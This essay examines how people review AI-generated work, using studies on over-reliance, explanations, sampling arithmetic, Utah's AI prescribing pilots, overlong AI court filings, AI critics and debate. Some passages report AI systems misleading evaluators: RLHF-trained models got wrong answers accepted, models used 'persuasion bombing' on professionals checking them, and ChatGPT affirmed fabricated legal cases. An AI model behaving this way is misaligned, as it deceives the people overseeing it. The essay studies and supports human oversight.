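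Training can produce misleading arguments even when nobody asks for them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the answers. The training did not make the models more accurate at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems. The size of the effect today is unknown, because the evaluators had little time and companies have since changed how they train models. Training that rewards human approval still rewards wrong answers that convince people.

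Arguing with the model is risky for the same reason. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research on "persuasion bombing", in which professionals tried to validate a model's output and the model responded with objections and persuasive arguments. ChatGPT responded similarly, though less forcefully, when the lawyer in *Mata* asked whether its cases were real.

### When explanations help

Explanations from AI tools can still help reviewers. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. In their experiments, people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced blind reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. On easy mazes, explanations made little difference because they saved little work. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations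 a Solution?* presents this as a reply to the many papers in which explanations had not helped.

Later results mostly fit that account. Cohen, Kraus and colleagues (2026) found that people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when it explained its answers, and 37.5% when it gave only a probability that it was right. They called this a "persuasion paradox" in the first version of their paper. They withdrew the phrase in August because the differences between their four conditions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). They now conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task.

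In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations apparently helped people accept good advice but didn't help with the reviewer's task of spotting bad advice.

An explanation can also distract from what it explains. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of people deciding whether to accept AI changes to a hospital rota. They liked the explanations but looked at them instead of the rota. They accepted as many changes as before and were no more confident.

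Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument suggests judging an explanation by whether it saves the reviewer work in checking the answer. A mark on a brain scan shows a radiologist where to look, and Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that such annotations helped clinicians make better decisions. A paragraph on why an innovation lacks promise gives the screener more to read without reducing what they have to verify.

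### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If persuasive text distorts judgement, reviewers could decide before reading it. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-review tool that shows reviewers the AI's evaluation only after they have completed their own, then highlights where the two differ. The paper doesn't test whether reviewers catch more errors this way.

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or click to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations. Participants also liked them least, so a firm that chooses review software by staff satisfaction might well drop them.

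Recording an answer before seeing the AI's had less encouraging results among professionals. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They may have become more attached to their answers after committing to them. Answering first didn't take them longer, perhaps because a radiologist has to study the X-ray anyway.

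Deciding first would take much longer for a 40-page report, since writing an independent version could take days. As a compromise, the reviewer can write down three things before reading: the contents they expect, which helps them notice omissions, the conclusion they expect, and the two or three facts it should depend on. This takes perhaps ten minutes and keeps the report from swaying the reviewer's view of the main point, though not of the details.

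Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's answer makes most sense when they have real expertise and the AI's mistakes would have serious consequences. The reviewer should then treat a disagreement as a reason to look at the evidence again, because the AI adds nothing if the reviewer always keeps their first answer.

### Rejecting correct outputs

In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer to 49, but the researchers first marked several of these wrong because they differed from the human solutions, which turned out to contain the errors.

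A reviewer who trusts the answer key would have overruled the model and made the result worse. This will happen more often as models improve, because when a person disagrees with a very accurate model, the person is more likely to be wrong.

Rejecting correct answers can cancel out the benefit of a review. Suppose a tool gets 95 of 100 answers right, so someone who accepts everything leaves five errors. A reviewer who catches three of the five but also replaces four correct answers with wrong ones leaves six. In the mammogram experiment, even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category in nearly 18% of the cases where the suggestion was right. In the brain scan research that Yesil describes, ignoring correct advice reduced accuracy more than trusting wrong advice did.

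Some people also reject outputs because a machine produced them. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in which education experts reviewed recommended grades for students' work. The experts saw identical recommendations, but some thought they came from an AI and others thought they came from a human grader. When a recommendation seemed too harsh, the experts who thought it came from an AI tended to compensate more. Since only the supposed source differed, at least one group must have corrected by the wrong amount.

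A reviewer who thinks an output is wrong should therefore state the right answer and find a source for it before changing anything. This takes longer than crossing out a sentence, but it is how the physicists discovered that their own solutions were wrong, and it adds no work when the reviewer has no objections.

### Whether liable professionals do better

Volunteers on the internet earn a few dollars and forget the task. A doctor or lawyer who signs something false may lose a licence, so one would expect more care. Professionals can certainly resist bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), doctors who received a recommended treatment chose the best option 56.3% of the time, although following every recommendation would have been right in fewer than a third of cases. They must have overruled many poor ones. (Their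 results were not significantly better than those of doctors without AI.)

More than 800 court decisions about licensed lawyers' AI errors show that liability doesn't guarantee such care. Liability may even lead people to avoid awkward information. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, writes that some decision-makers may prefer not to see how an AI reached its answer, especially when their own money and morals are at stake.

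Doctors vary widely in how often they correct AI-written notes. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write up consultations. 41% said they correct nearly all the notes, and 16% said they correct one in ten or fewer. Half were slightly concerned about their legal risk. Some of the doctors who rarely correct notes may have better software or patients with simpler problems, but the survey could not count the errors that doctors missed.

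The experiments also make errors much more common than they are in good systems. The radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40, and the primary care doctors saw four faulty drafts in 18. People are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

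Rare errors also affect reviewers' motivation. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that as AI becomes more reliable, getting people to oversee it properly becomes harder and more expensive. A reviewer who has found no errors in 200 outputs can reasonably expect to find none in the next one, and an employer can't easily tell whether that reviewer is still looking. Laboratory studies probably overstate how motivated professionals are to keep checking, because participants know that someone is measuring them and that the session will soon be over.

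In another respect, the experiments understate how many errors reviewers can catch. The film quiz and the mammograms tested whether people could tell that an answer was wrong by thinking about it, but a lawyer can look up the citations in a brief, however fluent it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which is another reason to expect better results where sources are at hand. A catch rate of around 30% is a reasonable first guess for a professional who reads a plausible draft and relies on judgement alone, but it is far too low for someone who opens every source, at least for errors that the source would reveal.

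## How to decide how much to check

A long output can cite more sources than anyone has time to open. Simple arithmetic helps a reviewer choose which claims to check and when to stop. Most of the numbers are guesses, but even rough guesses can show that a plan would leave ten times too many errors in the output.

Suppose a council engineer has to approve an AI-drafted report on whether an old road bridge can stay open. The report makes 60 claims. Before checking any of them, the engineer could:

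1. List the claims, and add anything the report should mention but doesn't. "The 2019 inspection found corrosion and recommended a 7.5-tonne limit" counts as two claims.
2. Rank the claims by the harm an error would do. A wrong weight limit could kill someone, a wrong repair estimate could waste money, and a wrong opening date would be slightly embarrassing.
3. Decide how many surviving errors would be tolerable at each level of harm.
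4. Choose, for each level, whether to check every claim or only a sample.
5. Write down what will happen if an error turns up.

Audit firms already review more when more risk remains after other safeguards, and these steps apply the same idea to the parts of a single output.

To decide which outputs to check, the engineer needs to know how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Even a reliable confidence score would indicate only the likelihood, and the share of outputs flagged for low confidence can depend on how the model is set up. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic, using eight reasonable set-ups, and flagged for human review every label with a confidence score below 0.99. The set-ups were about equally accurate, at 68–70%, but the share of flagged labels ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Part of that spread comes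 from how Yorke extracted the scores, because some set-ups had the model write text before its answer.

### Why longer outputs need better checking

With *N* claims, an error rate of *p* and a catch rate of *d*, the expected number of surviving errors is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*).

If each of the bridge report's 60 claims has a 1% chance of being wrong and the engineer catches 80% of errors, an average of 60 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.12 errors survive review, or about one error in every eight such reports. At the same rates, a 600-claim report is left with an average of 1.2 errors. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 11% for the 60-claim report and 70% for the 600-claim report.

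The engineer needs a catch rate of 98% to get back to 0.12 errors in the longer report. That means missing only one error in 50 instead of one in five, while checking ten times as many claims. The catch rate is more likely to fall, because reviewers hurry. A rule that "a person must check the report" therefore offers less protection as reports get longer.

A better model also solves the problem. If only 0.1% of claims are wrong, the 600-claim report is back to 0.12 surviving errors at the old catch rate. The engineer can also ask for a shorter report, since claims the decision doesn't need can still be wrong and take time to check.

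The total number of errors matters when a single decision depends on the whole report, because any one of several errors might close a safe bridge or keep a dangerous one open. If each error does separate harm, as in a catalogue where a wrong entry misleads only the people who look it up, then a 600-claim report is no worse than the ten short ones it replaces, which would also leave 1.2 errors between them.

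### When a single claim is worth checking

Leaving a claim unchecked costs *p* × loss on average, where the loss is the harm done if the claim is wrong and nobody notices. A check prevents the share *d* of that, so it is worth doing when

*p* × *d* × loss > cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes five minutes of the engineer's time, which costs £5. With *p* at 1% and *d* at 80%, the loss has to exceed 5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8) = £625 for the check to be worthwhile. A wrong opening date might cost £50 to put right, so the engineer can skip it. A wrong price for steel might add £20,000 to a contract, so checking it saves £160 on average. The weight limit is worth checking even without an exact value for a life, because a mistake could kill someone and that loss is clearly greater than £625.

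A second check of the same claim is worth less than the first. If the first check finds no error, the chance that the claim is wrong drops to about 0.2%. A second £5 check, equally good and independent of the first, is then worth paying for only if the loss from an error would exceed about £3,100.

The inputs differ from claim to claim. If a quotation supports the argument suspiciously well, a reviewer might put *p* at 10%, and the £625 falls to £62.50. Checks also take less time when several claims share a source. Once the engineer has the 2019 inspection open, confirming a sixth figure from it takes seconds. The formula leaves out the risk that the reviewer wrongly changes a true claim. This risk matters most for checks that rely on judgement.

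The loss from a wrong decision has to include harm to other people. An immigration department pays for the five minutes an officer spends checking, but the applicant suffers most of the harm from a wrong refusal. A department that counts only its own losses will check too little. The UK's data protection regulator considers spot checks insufficient for decisions about individuals.

### What a clean sample can tell you

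The engineer might decide to check only some of the low-harm claims. If the error rate is *p*, a randomly chosen claim is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineer wants a sample large enough that a bad report would rarely pass. If "rarely" means a probability of at most α, then (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α, which rearranges to

*n* ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*).

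At 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The engineer needs to check 59 claims and find no errors to support an error rate below 5%, or 299 to support a rate below 1%. Dividing 3 by *p* gives a quick approximation of 60 and 300. "95% confidence" means that if the report's error rate were 5% or more, 59 checks would find no errors at most one time in 20.

This assumes that the engineer recognises every error in the sample. Otherwise, the formula must use the rate of recognised errors, *p* × *d*, instead of *p*.

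| Error rate to rule out | Reviewer catches every error | Catches 80% | Catches 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 998 |

The last column uses the rough catch rate of a professional who reads a plausible draft without opening the sources. At that rate, sampling saves little work, and checking fewer claims properly would be better.

The formula also assumes a random sample. Checking only the first 59 claims is not enough, because a model may make more mistakes late in a long document. Picking whole pages is risky too, since errors often cluster, and a reviewer could check three clean pages and miss the one bad table. Drawing individual claims at random from the full list avoids these problems. If the sample is a large part of the output, the formula gives a larger sample than necessary. In a 600-claim report, about 235 clean claims are enough to support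 an error rate below 1%. Checking a sample of claims does not show whether the report left something out.

Sampling is a good way to judge whether the output is good enough overall when errors are small and fairly common, but a bad way to find a rare, serious error. If one claim in 600 is dangerously wrong, a random sample of 59 has about a 10% chance of including it, and a sample of 299 has about a 50% chance. Even if a sample of 59 contains no errors, the rest of the report could still contain more than 20. The engineer should therefore check every claim that could get someone killed and sample only lower-stakes details, such as dates.

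### What to do about the first error

Suppose the engineer plans to check 59 claims and the 40th is wrong. Correcting it and finishing the sample isn't enough to justify approving the report. The calculation only works for a sample with no errors, and correcting one claim doesn't fix any errors in the hundreds that the engineer hasn't checked.

A plan can allow for one error if the sample is larger from the start. Checking 93 claims and accepting at most one error gives the same 95% confidence as checking 59 and accepting none. The engineer has to choose between these plans before checking begins. Someone who starts with 59, finds an error and then extends the sample to 93 will pass a report with a 5% error rate about 7.5% of the time, instead of 5%. Someone who keeps extending the sample until the result looks acceptable will pass such a report even more often.

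A zero-error plan also rejects many good reports. If only 1% of claims are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 45% chance of containing at least one error, and so of failing the report. The larger plan reduces that chance of failure to 24%. Its 34 extra checks may well be worth doing if rejection means sending everything back.

The kind of error often matters more than the number. If the report gives a length in feet where the source has metres, the engineer should check every measurement, and probably doesn't need to recheck the names. One invented source is a reason to look up all of them, which is cheap. A sensible rule, written down before the review starts, might be:

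- After a minor error, check every claim of the same kind.
- After a second minor error of a different kind, check everything at that level of harm.
- After any error that could have changed the decision, stop and return the draft.

A new draft needs a new sample, because the old results describe text that no longer exists.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

The catch rate is the hardest number to guess. One way to measure it is with seeded errors. If a colleague plants 20 mistakes in the report and the engineer finds 16, the catch rate is about 80% for mistakes of that kind. (Someone then has to take the other four out.)

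Two reviewers can estimate how many errors remain without planting any. Suppose Ana finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. Ben found two-thirds of Ana's errors. If he also found two-thirds of *all* the errors, there are about 15 in total (12 × 10 ÷ 8). Together they found 14, so about one remains. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The error estimate is rough with numbers this small. If the two lists have no errors in common, the method gives no estimate, but the lack of overlap is a sign that both reviewers are missing a lot.

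The method assumes that Ana and Ben miss errors independently. They need to work separately, and even that may not be enough. If the report contains five more errors that neither could have spotted, perhaps because both lack the same old drawings, the true total is 20 but the estimate is still 15.

Less extreme differences in difficulty also bias the estimate. Suppose there are 100 errors. Both reviewers catch all of the 50 easy ones, and each misses 40% of the 50 hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 20 errors, and 8 escape both because all the misses fall among the hard errors. If the misses were spread evenly over all 100 errors, only about 4 would escape both. The formula gives a total of about 94 errors, and the reviewers have already found 92, so the estimate is that 2 errors remain instead of 8.

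Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this to AI models that write and test software. The chance that one model makes an error and another misses it is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. People's errors overlap too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The overlap may be greater for models that share training data, and Ghanem cites evidence that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve.

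Yorke's experiment shows how misleading agreement can be. On 191 of 1,199 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label but the human coders had chosen a different one. That is 21% of the questions on which the set-ups were unanimous. Some of the human labels may be wrong, and eight versions of one model are about as far from independent as reviewers can be. But a firm that runs the same model twice and compares the answers is doing much the same thing.

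To test whether a checker shares the writer's blind spots, Ghanem proposes dividing its miss rate on the writer's errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. If an AI checker misses 10% of the planted errors but 30% of the writer's, the ratio is 3, and the usual estimate of how many errors remain will be far too low. Giving the reviewers different starting points should help. Ana could begin with the report and look up its sources, while Ben begins with the bridge's file and works out what the report should say.

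### Utah's prescribing pilots

In autumn 2026 Utah allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. The AI can prescribe only approved creams and other topical treatments, and only to adults without severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that subscriptions start at $4.99 a month. That would pay for perhaps two minutes of a physician's time. The company could hardly afford to have physicians check everything forever, and the pilot reduces their checking in three stages.

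Published accounts of the stages differ. The table compares ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | The state's FAQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A physician approves each prescription, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
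| 2 | A physician reviews prescriptions daily after the AI issues them, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly after the AI issues them |
| 3 | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly audit of at least 10%, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

According to the FAQ, a pilot can apply to leave the first stage once physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and it has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. Hard stops are rules that block a prescription, for example if the patient is pregnant or under 18.

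Requiring 95% agreement is not very demanding, since it allows one disputed prescription in 20. Nolla already reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier use. If the state judged the tool on only 100 cases and found 95 agreements, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 90%. This standard seems defensible for acne creams, where most mistakes will be mild and easy to reverse, but it would be reckless for a blood thinner.

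Agreement is also an uncertain measure of error. Doctronic, another company in Utah's programme, has an AI that renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, while either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. Nolla's 95% threshold falls between those figures, so the same record could pass or fail depending on how the state counts agreement. Counting agreement by either physician is lenient, because a second opinion can only raise the score. These were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

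A percentage also gives a disagreement about a moisturiser the same weight as one about a dangerous drug interaction. Utah has partly dealt with this. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early update on the pilot, the state's AI office reports that Doctronic graded disagreements by risk and that none was above "minor-to-moderate".

The rule about hard stops allows no misses, but the strength of the evidence from meeting it depends on how many patients should have triggered one. Suppose 300 people use the app and 30 of them should be blocked. If the AI blocks all 30, that only supports a miss rate below about 10%. The state could get much better evidence by running 299 made-up pregnant patients through the system in an afternoon. It plans to have outside auditors stress-test the safeguards, but such tests can't cover a real patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant.

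Utah set higher thresholds for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion Health could pass the first stage with four disagreements, which would support a true disagreement rate below about 3.6%. Supporting a rate below 1% would take 299 requests without a disagreement, so even a perfect 250 would fall slightly short. The second stage allows up to nine disagreements, which would support a rate below about 1.6%. The better evidence therefore arrives only after the AI has started issuing prescriptions without prior review.

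Doctronic's original terms had a different weakness. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gives no pass mark. It covers about 190 drugs, yet the pilot was to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. If ten of those had been for blood thinners, ten error-free results would still have been consistent with an error rate of one in four for those drugs. This calculation supports the state's later change to the terms, under which each group of medications advances only after 250 prescriptions in that group.

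Reviewing prescriptions after the AI issues them reduces the harm from each error by shortening the time a patient spends on the wrong treatment, but it doesn't reduce the number of errors that reach patients. Using the wrong acne cream for a day or a week, for example, is usually tolerable.

Utah has also set a rule in advance for serious errors. Under the FAQ, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the AI then stops prescribing on its own while physicians resume reviewing everything. This is a good rule, but it applies only after someone is hurt and someone reports it. The FAQ doesn't specify how many errors in a routine audit would have the same effect.

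The monthly audit of 10% of prescriptions, like the Home Office's sample of asylum summaries, mainly tests the tool. It can show whether the tool has got worse, but only if the sample is big enough. If the error rate had risen to 5% and physicians caught 80% of the errors in their sample, auditing 100 of 1,000 monthly prescriptions would give them about a 98% chance of noticing at least one error. If there were only 100 prescriptions a month, they would audit ten and probably notice no errors. A minimum number, such as 74 a month or every prescription if there are fewer, would work better than a percentage.

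## How to review work too long for one person to read

In 2026 a litigant without a lawyer filed a 300-page skeleton argument, generated by ChatGPT, in the UK's Employment Appeal Tribunal. A skeleton argument should be a short outline of what a party will say at the hearing, but this one ran to 132,000 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it once takes just over nine hours, and the other side's lawyers have to read it too. The judge responded by warning litigants without lawyers about AI.

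It is unclear how much of the courts' workload comes from filings like this. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March. It also reports that judges blame AI for adding to the volume and complexity of submissions. But judges describe the evidence about complexity as anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026).

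### Capping the length

Sir Colin Birss, who became head of civil justice in England and Wales in November 2026, wants to limit litigants in person to perhaps five pages for explaining their case, with unlimited exhibits. He calls this an "incredibly simple" solution (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). The UK's top courts already have page limits, but many lower courts have none. Five pages as full as those of the 300-page skeleton would take about nine minutes to read.

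A submitter can meet a page cap with very little effort, since a model can cut a draft to five pages in seconds. But the short version may simply be denser. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) points out that compressing a text to a fixed length while keeping its scope is now an ordinary task for a language model. A litigant who doesn't know the law may also cut the best argument and keep the worst. Judges can reduce that risk by allowing extra pages when someone gives a good reason.

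The limit has to cover everything a party files, because a party could get around a limit per document by filing more documents. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, describes a claimant who asked an employment tribunal to reconsider her award and sent four documents totalling 47 pages, which the judge thought AI had written. The judge refused the application, but she had already won more than £53,000 for discrimination and harassment, so a long AI-written filing doesn't mean that the person who filed it has a bad case.

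Many reviewers can't limit the length of the work they review. A drug regulator needs the trial data, and a company that has just rewritten a million lines of code can't review the change from a short excerpt.

### Asking for the claims and their sources

The reviewer can instead leave the document at its full length and ask for a short statement to go with it. For each claim that the submitter wants the reviewer to rely on, the statement would give:

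- the claim, in one sentence;
- the source, with the page and the exact words;
- the conclusion that depends on it.

Suppose the 300-page skeleton could be reduced to 40 such claims. At five minutes each, a judge could check them all in three hours and 20 minutes, about a third of the time it would take just to read the skeleton.

This works only if the reviewer ignores any claim not in the statement. Otherwise the submitter can list 40 safe claims and leave the doubtful ones on page 212, where they may still influence the decision. Mathematicians do something similar when they read the statement of a machine-checked theorem and leave the proof to software, but no software guarantees that the rest of a legal argument is coherent.

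A reviewer also can't find an omission, such as a settlement the claimant signed, by checking a list of claims. In court, the opponent will probably bring up the settlement. When the submitter and the reviewer work for the same employer, there may be no opponent, so somebody has to look through the underlying file.

### Dividing the work

Five people could each read the skeleton in under two hours. Together they would still spend about nine hours reading, plus time comparing notes, but they could finish in a morning.

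Dividing a document by pages, the obvious method, is bad for finding contradictions. If page 40 gives the date of dismissal as 3 May and page 240 gives it as 3 June, two different readers may each see a date that looks sensible. If five readers take equal blocks and contradictions are scattered at random, only about one pair of conflicting statements in five falls within a single reader's block.

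Reviewers usually do better to divide long work by type of claim. One person checks every date and figure, another checks every cited case, and a third follows the main argument from beginning to end. The person checking dates can search for them without reading everything in between. A few claims should go to two people who don't confer, because the overlap between the errors they find can be used to estimate how many both missed.

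Dividing the work fails when each reviewer assumes that someone else has checked the difficult part, as may have happened with the invented references at NeurIPS. A written list of who checks what would at least show which claims nobody has been assigned to check.

### Making the submitter pay

AI has made long documents quick to write but not to read, and the burden usually falls on the reader. *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports that Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor, thinks this has changed the "economics of litigation" and wants judges to use their powers over costs in response.

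A costs order, which makes one party pay some of the other's legal expenses, could deter a company that files hundreds of weak claims. It is less useful against a person who has lost their job and has no money, and it comes after the opponent has done the reading. Employment tribunals normally leave each side to pay its own costs. Changing this would deter some people with good claims, because they can't be sure of winning.

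Fees charged in advance avoid the delay. The European Patent Office charges for each page of a patent application after the 35th and for each claim (a statement defining what the invention covers) after the 15th, but applicants have adapted. Naito cites research showing that after the office raised its claim fees in 2008, the number of claims fell but the breadth of protection stayed the same. In another system, where claims cost extra but length effectively did not, descriptions grew longer for two decades.

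The submitter can also be required to do some of the checking. For example, an employee who wants approval for a 100-page AI report could have to open the sources and supply the page numbers first. The Linux kernel's rules on bug fixes similarly require a contributor's AI assistant to test a fix before a maintainer sees it. For most employers, requiring this work is better than charging a fee, because it improves the document and doesn't favour whoever has the largest budget. The reviewer should still repeat some of the checks, since the submitter wants the document to pass.

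### Limiting the number of submissions

A page limit doesn't help much if people respond by sending ten times as many documents. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Naito cites these figures from the trade publication Nikkei xTECH, which linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month doesn't establish a trend, but no patent office could hire enough examiners in a month to match that increase.

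*Flow-by-Flow* starts from a simple condition. If *V* is the number of submissions in a period, *L* the time needed to review each one properly, and *C* the reviewers' available time, then proper review requires

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

When the workload exceeds *C*, institutions usually keep approving work but give each item less attention. Naito cites research by Frakes and Wasserman on patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application. These examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid.

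If an office has twice the capacity it needs today and its workload grows by 30% a year, it will run out of capacity in about 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Doubling the staff would add another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% would extend the original 2.6 years to about five, and with no growth the office would never run out. Naito therefore argues that hiring and better tools only postpone the problem, whereas limits on what people may submit can change how fast the workload grows.

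A more accurate model doesn't necessarily reduce the number of harmful approvals. If the number of applications triples while better screening halves the share of harmful ones that get approved, harmful approvals rise by half.

In Naito's design, each verified person gets an allowance of submissions. Software scores each submission by things it can count, such as pages, claims and references, without judging quality. Reviewers then work a fixed number of hours, and whatever they don't finish waits. Submissions that exceed the allowance or score too high need an extra step that requires the submitter's time instead of money. Naito's example is waiting in person at an office for two hours or more per submission. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it only to show that a suitable step is possible.

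The benefits are modest even on Naito's own assumptions. In a simulation, the full design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. Most of that advantage disappeared if people learned to game the score within about six years, and Naito concedes that they might need only one or two. By year ten, half of the demand in the median case still exceeded capacity. The inputs were assumed ranges, not measurements, so the numbers are best read as illustrating which parts of the design matter. The limit on the number of submissions holds up best, but it also needs a cap on length if people respond by making each submission longer.

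Limits of this kind suit journals and websites. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv restricted each person to two submissions a month. Courts have less freedom to set limits because people have a right to bring a case. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that warning from a judge in British Columbia. But a worker with three genuine complaints should not have to wait until next month to file the third. California's limit is narrower and applies only to people whom a court has already found to be vexatious litigants, who need a judge's permission to file a new case without a lawyer.

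### A model that lists suspected errors

Asking a model to look for mistakes in the 300 pages is safer than relying on its summary, because a person can confirm or dismiss each reported mistake by opening the page. Birss considers AI summaries safe when the reader already knows the text, but a reviewer who hasn't read the filing doesn't know it.

A useful list of suspected errors gives the location of each one, its exact wording, and the source passage that contradicts it. Zhang and colleagues designed their document-review tool to supply this sort of evidence for every criterion it assesses, so a reviewer can check the tool's findings without redoing the whole evaluation. They demonstrated it on one paper and did not measure its accuracy.

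An early OpenAI paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022), found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

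Errors in long scientific papers proved much harder to find. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) tested models on 83 papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model found 21% of them, and only about 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded. At the 6% rate, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each reported error needs nearly 50 minutes to confirm one known error.

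Those models are now old, and current ones are clearly better at this. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed mistakes in physicists' own solutions. Birss says he and some other judges ask AI to look for internal inconsistencies in judgments, and that it is "actually quite good at that". This is a sensible use of AI because finding an inconsistency requires comparing every page with every other, but a person can confirm one in a minute.

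A reviewer can check a model's list of suspected errors without reading the whole document. If the model finds a contradiction between pages 40 and 240, the reviewer needs only those two pages to verify it. Naito objects that a model's verification "must itself be verified", so AI review ends up with the same overloaded humans. This is a good argument against approving a document because a model found nothing wrong with it, but a much weaker one against using a model to list suspected errors. The model may still miss other errors, which the reviewer can test for by planting known errors in the document and checking whether the model finds them.

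### Two models arguing before a human judge

In a debate, two models read a long document and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, and a person who has read only their arguments decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, because the liar has to keep the whole story consistent while the opponent only has to find one flaw in it.

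For the skeleton argument, the question might be whether the claimant complained to her manager before her dismissal. One model generates an argument that she did, quoting an email on page 88. The other generates a rebuttal, quoting the email's next line as evidence that it is about somebody else's complaint. The judge reads only these two short arguments and the email.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested whether debate could help people answer questions about a short story they hadn't read. The AI debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and quotations, which software checked against the text. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people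 judging disputed COVID-19 claims were about 10% more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser.

These results are encouraging because a single persuasive explanation often makes reviewers worse at spotting errors, and a debate gives them a reason to doubt each side. But in both experiments the judge had a clear question to answer, whereas someone reviewing a 300-page document doesn't know at the start where it is wrong. If both models miss the withdrawn warning on page 143, it won't come up in the debate. Debate is therefore most useful late in a review, after someone has identified the disputed claims that matter a great deal.

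### Where AI reviewers are weak

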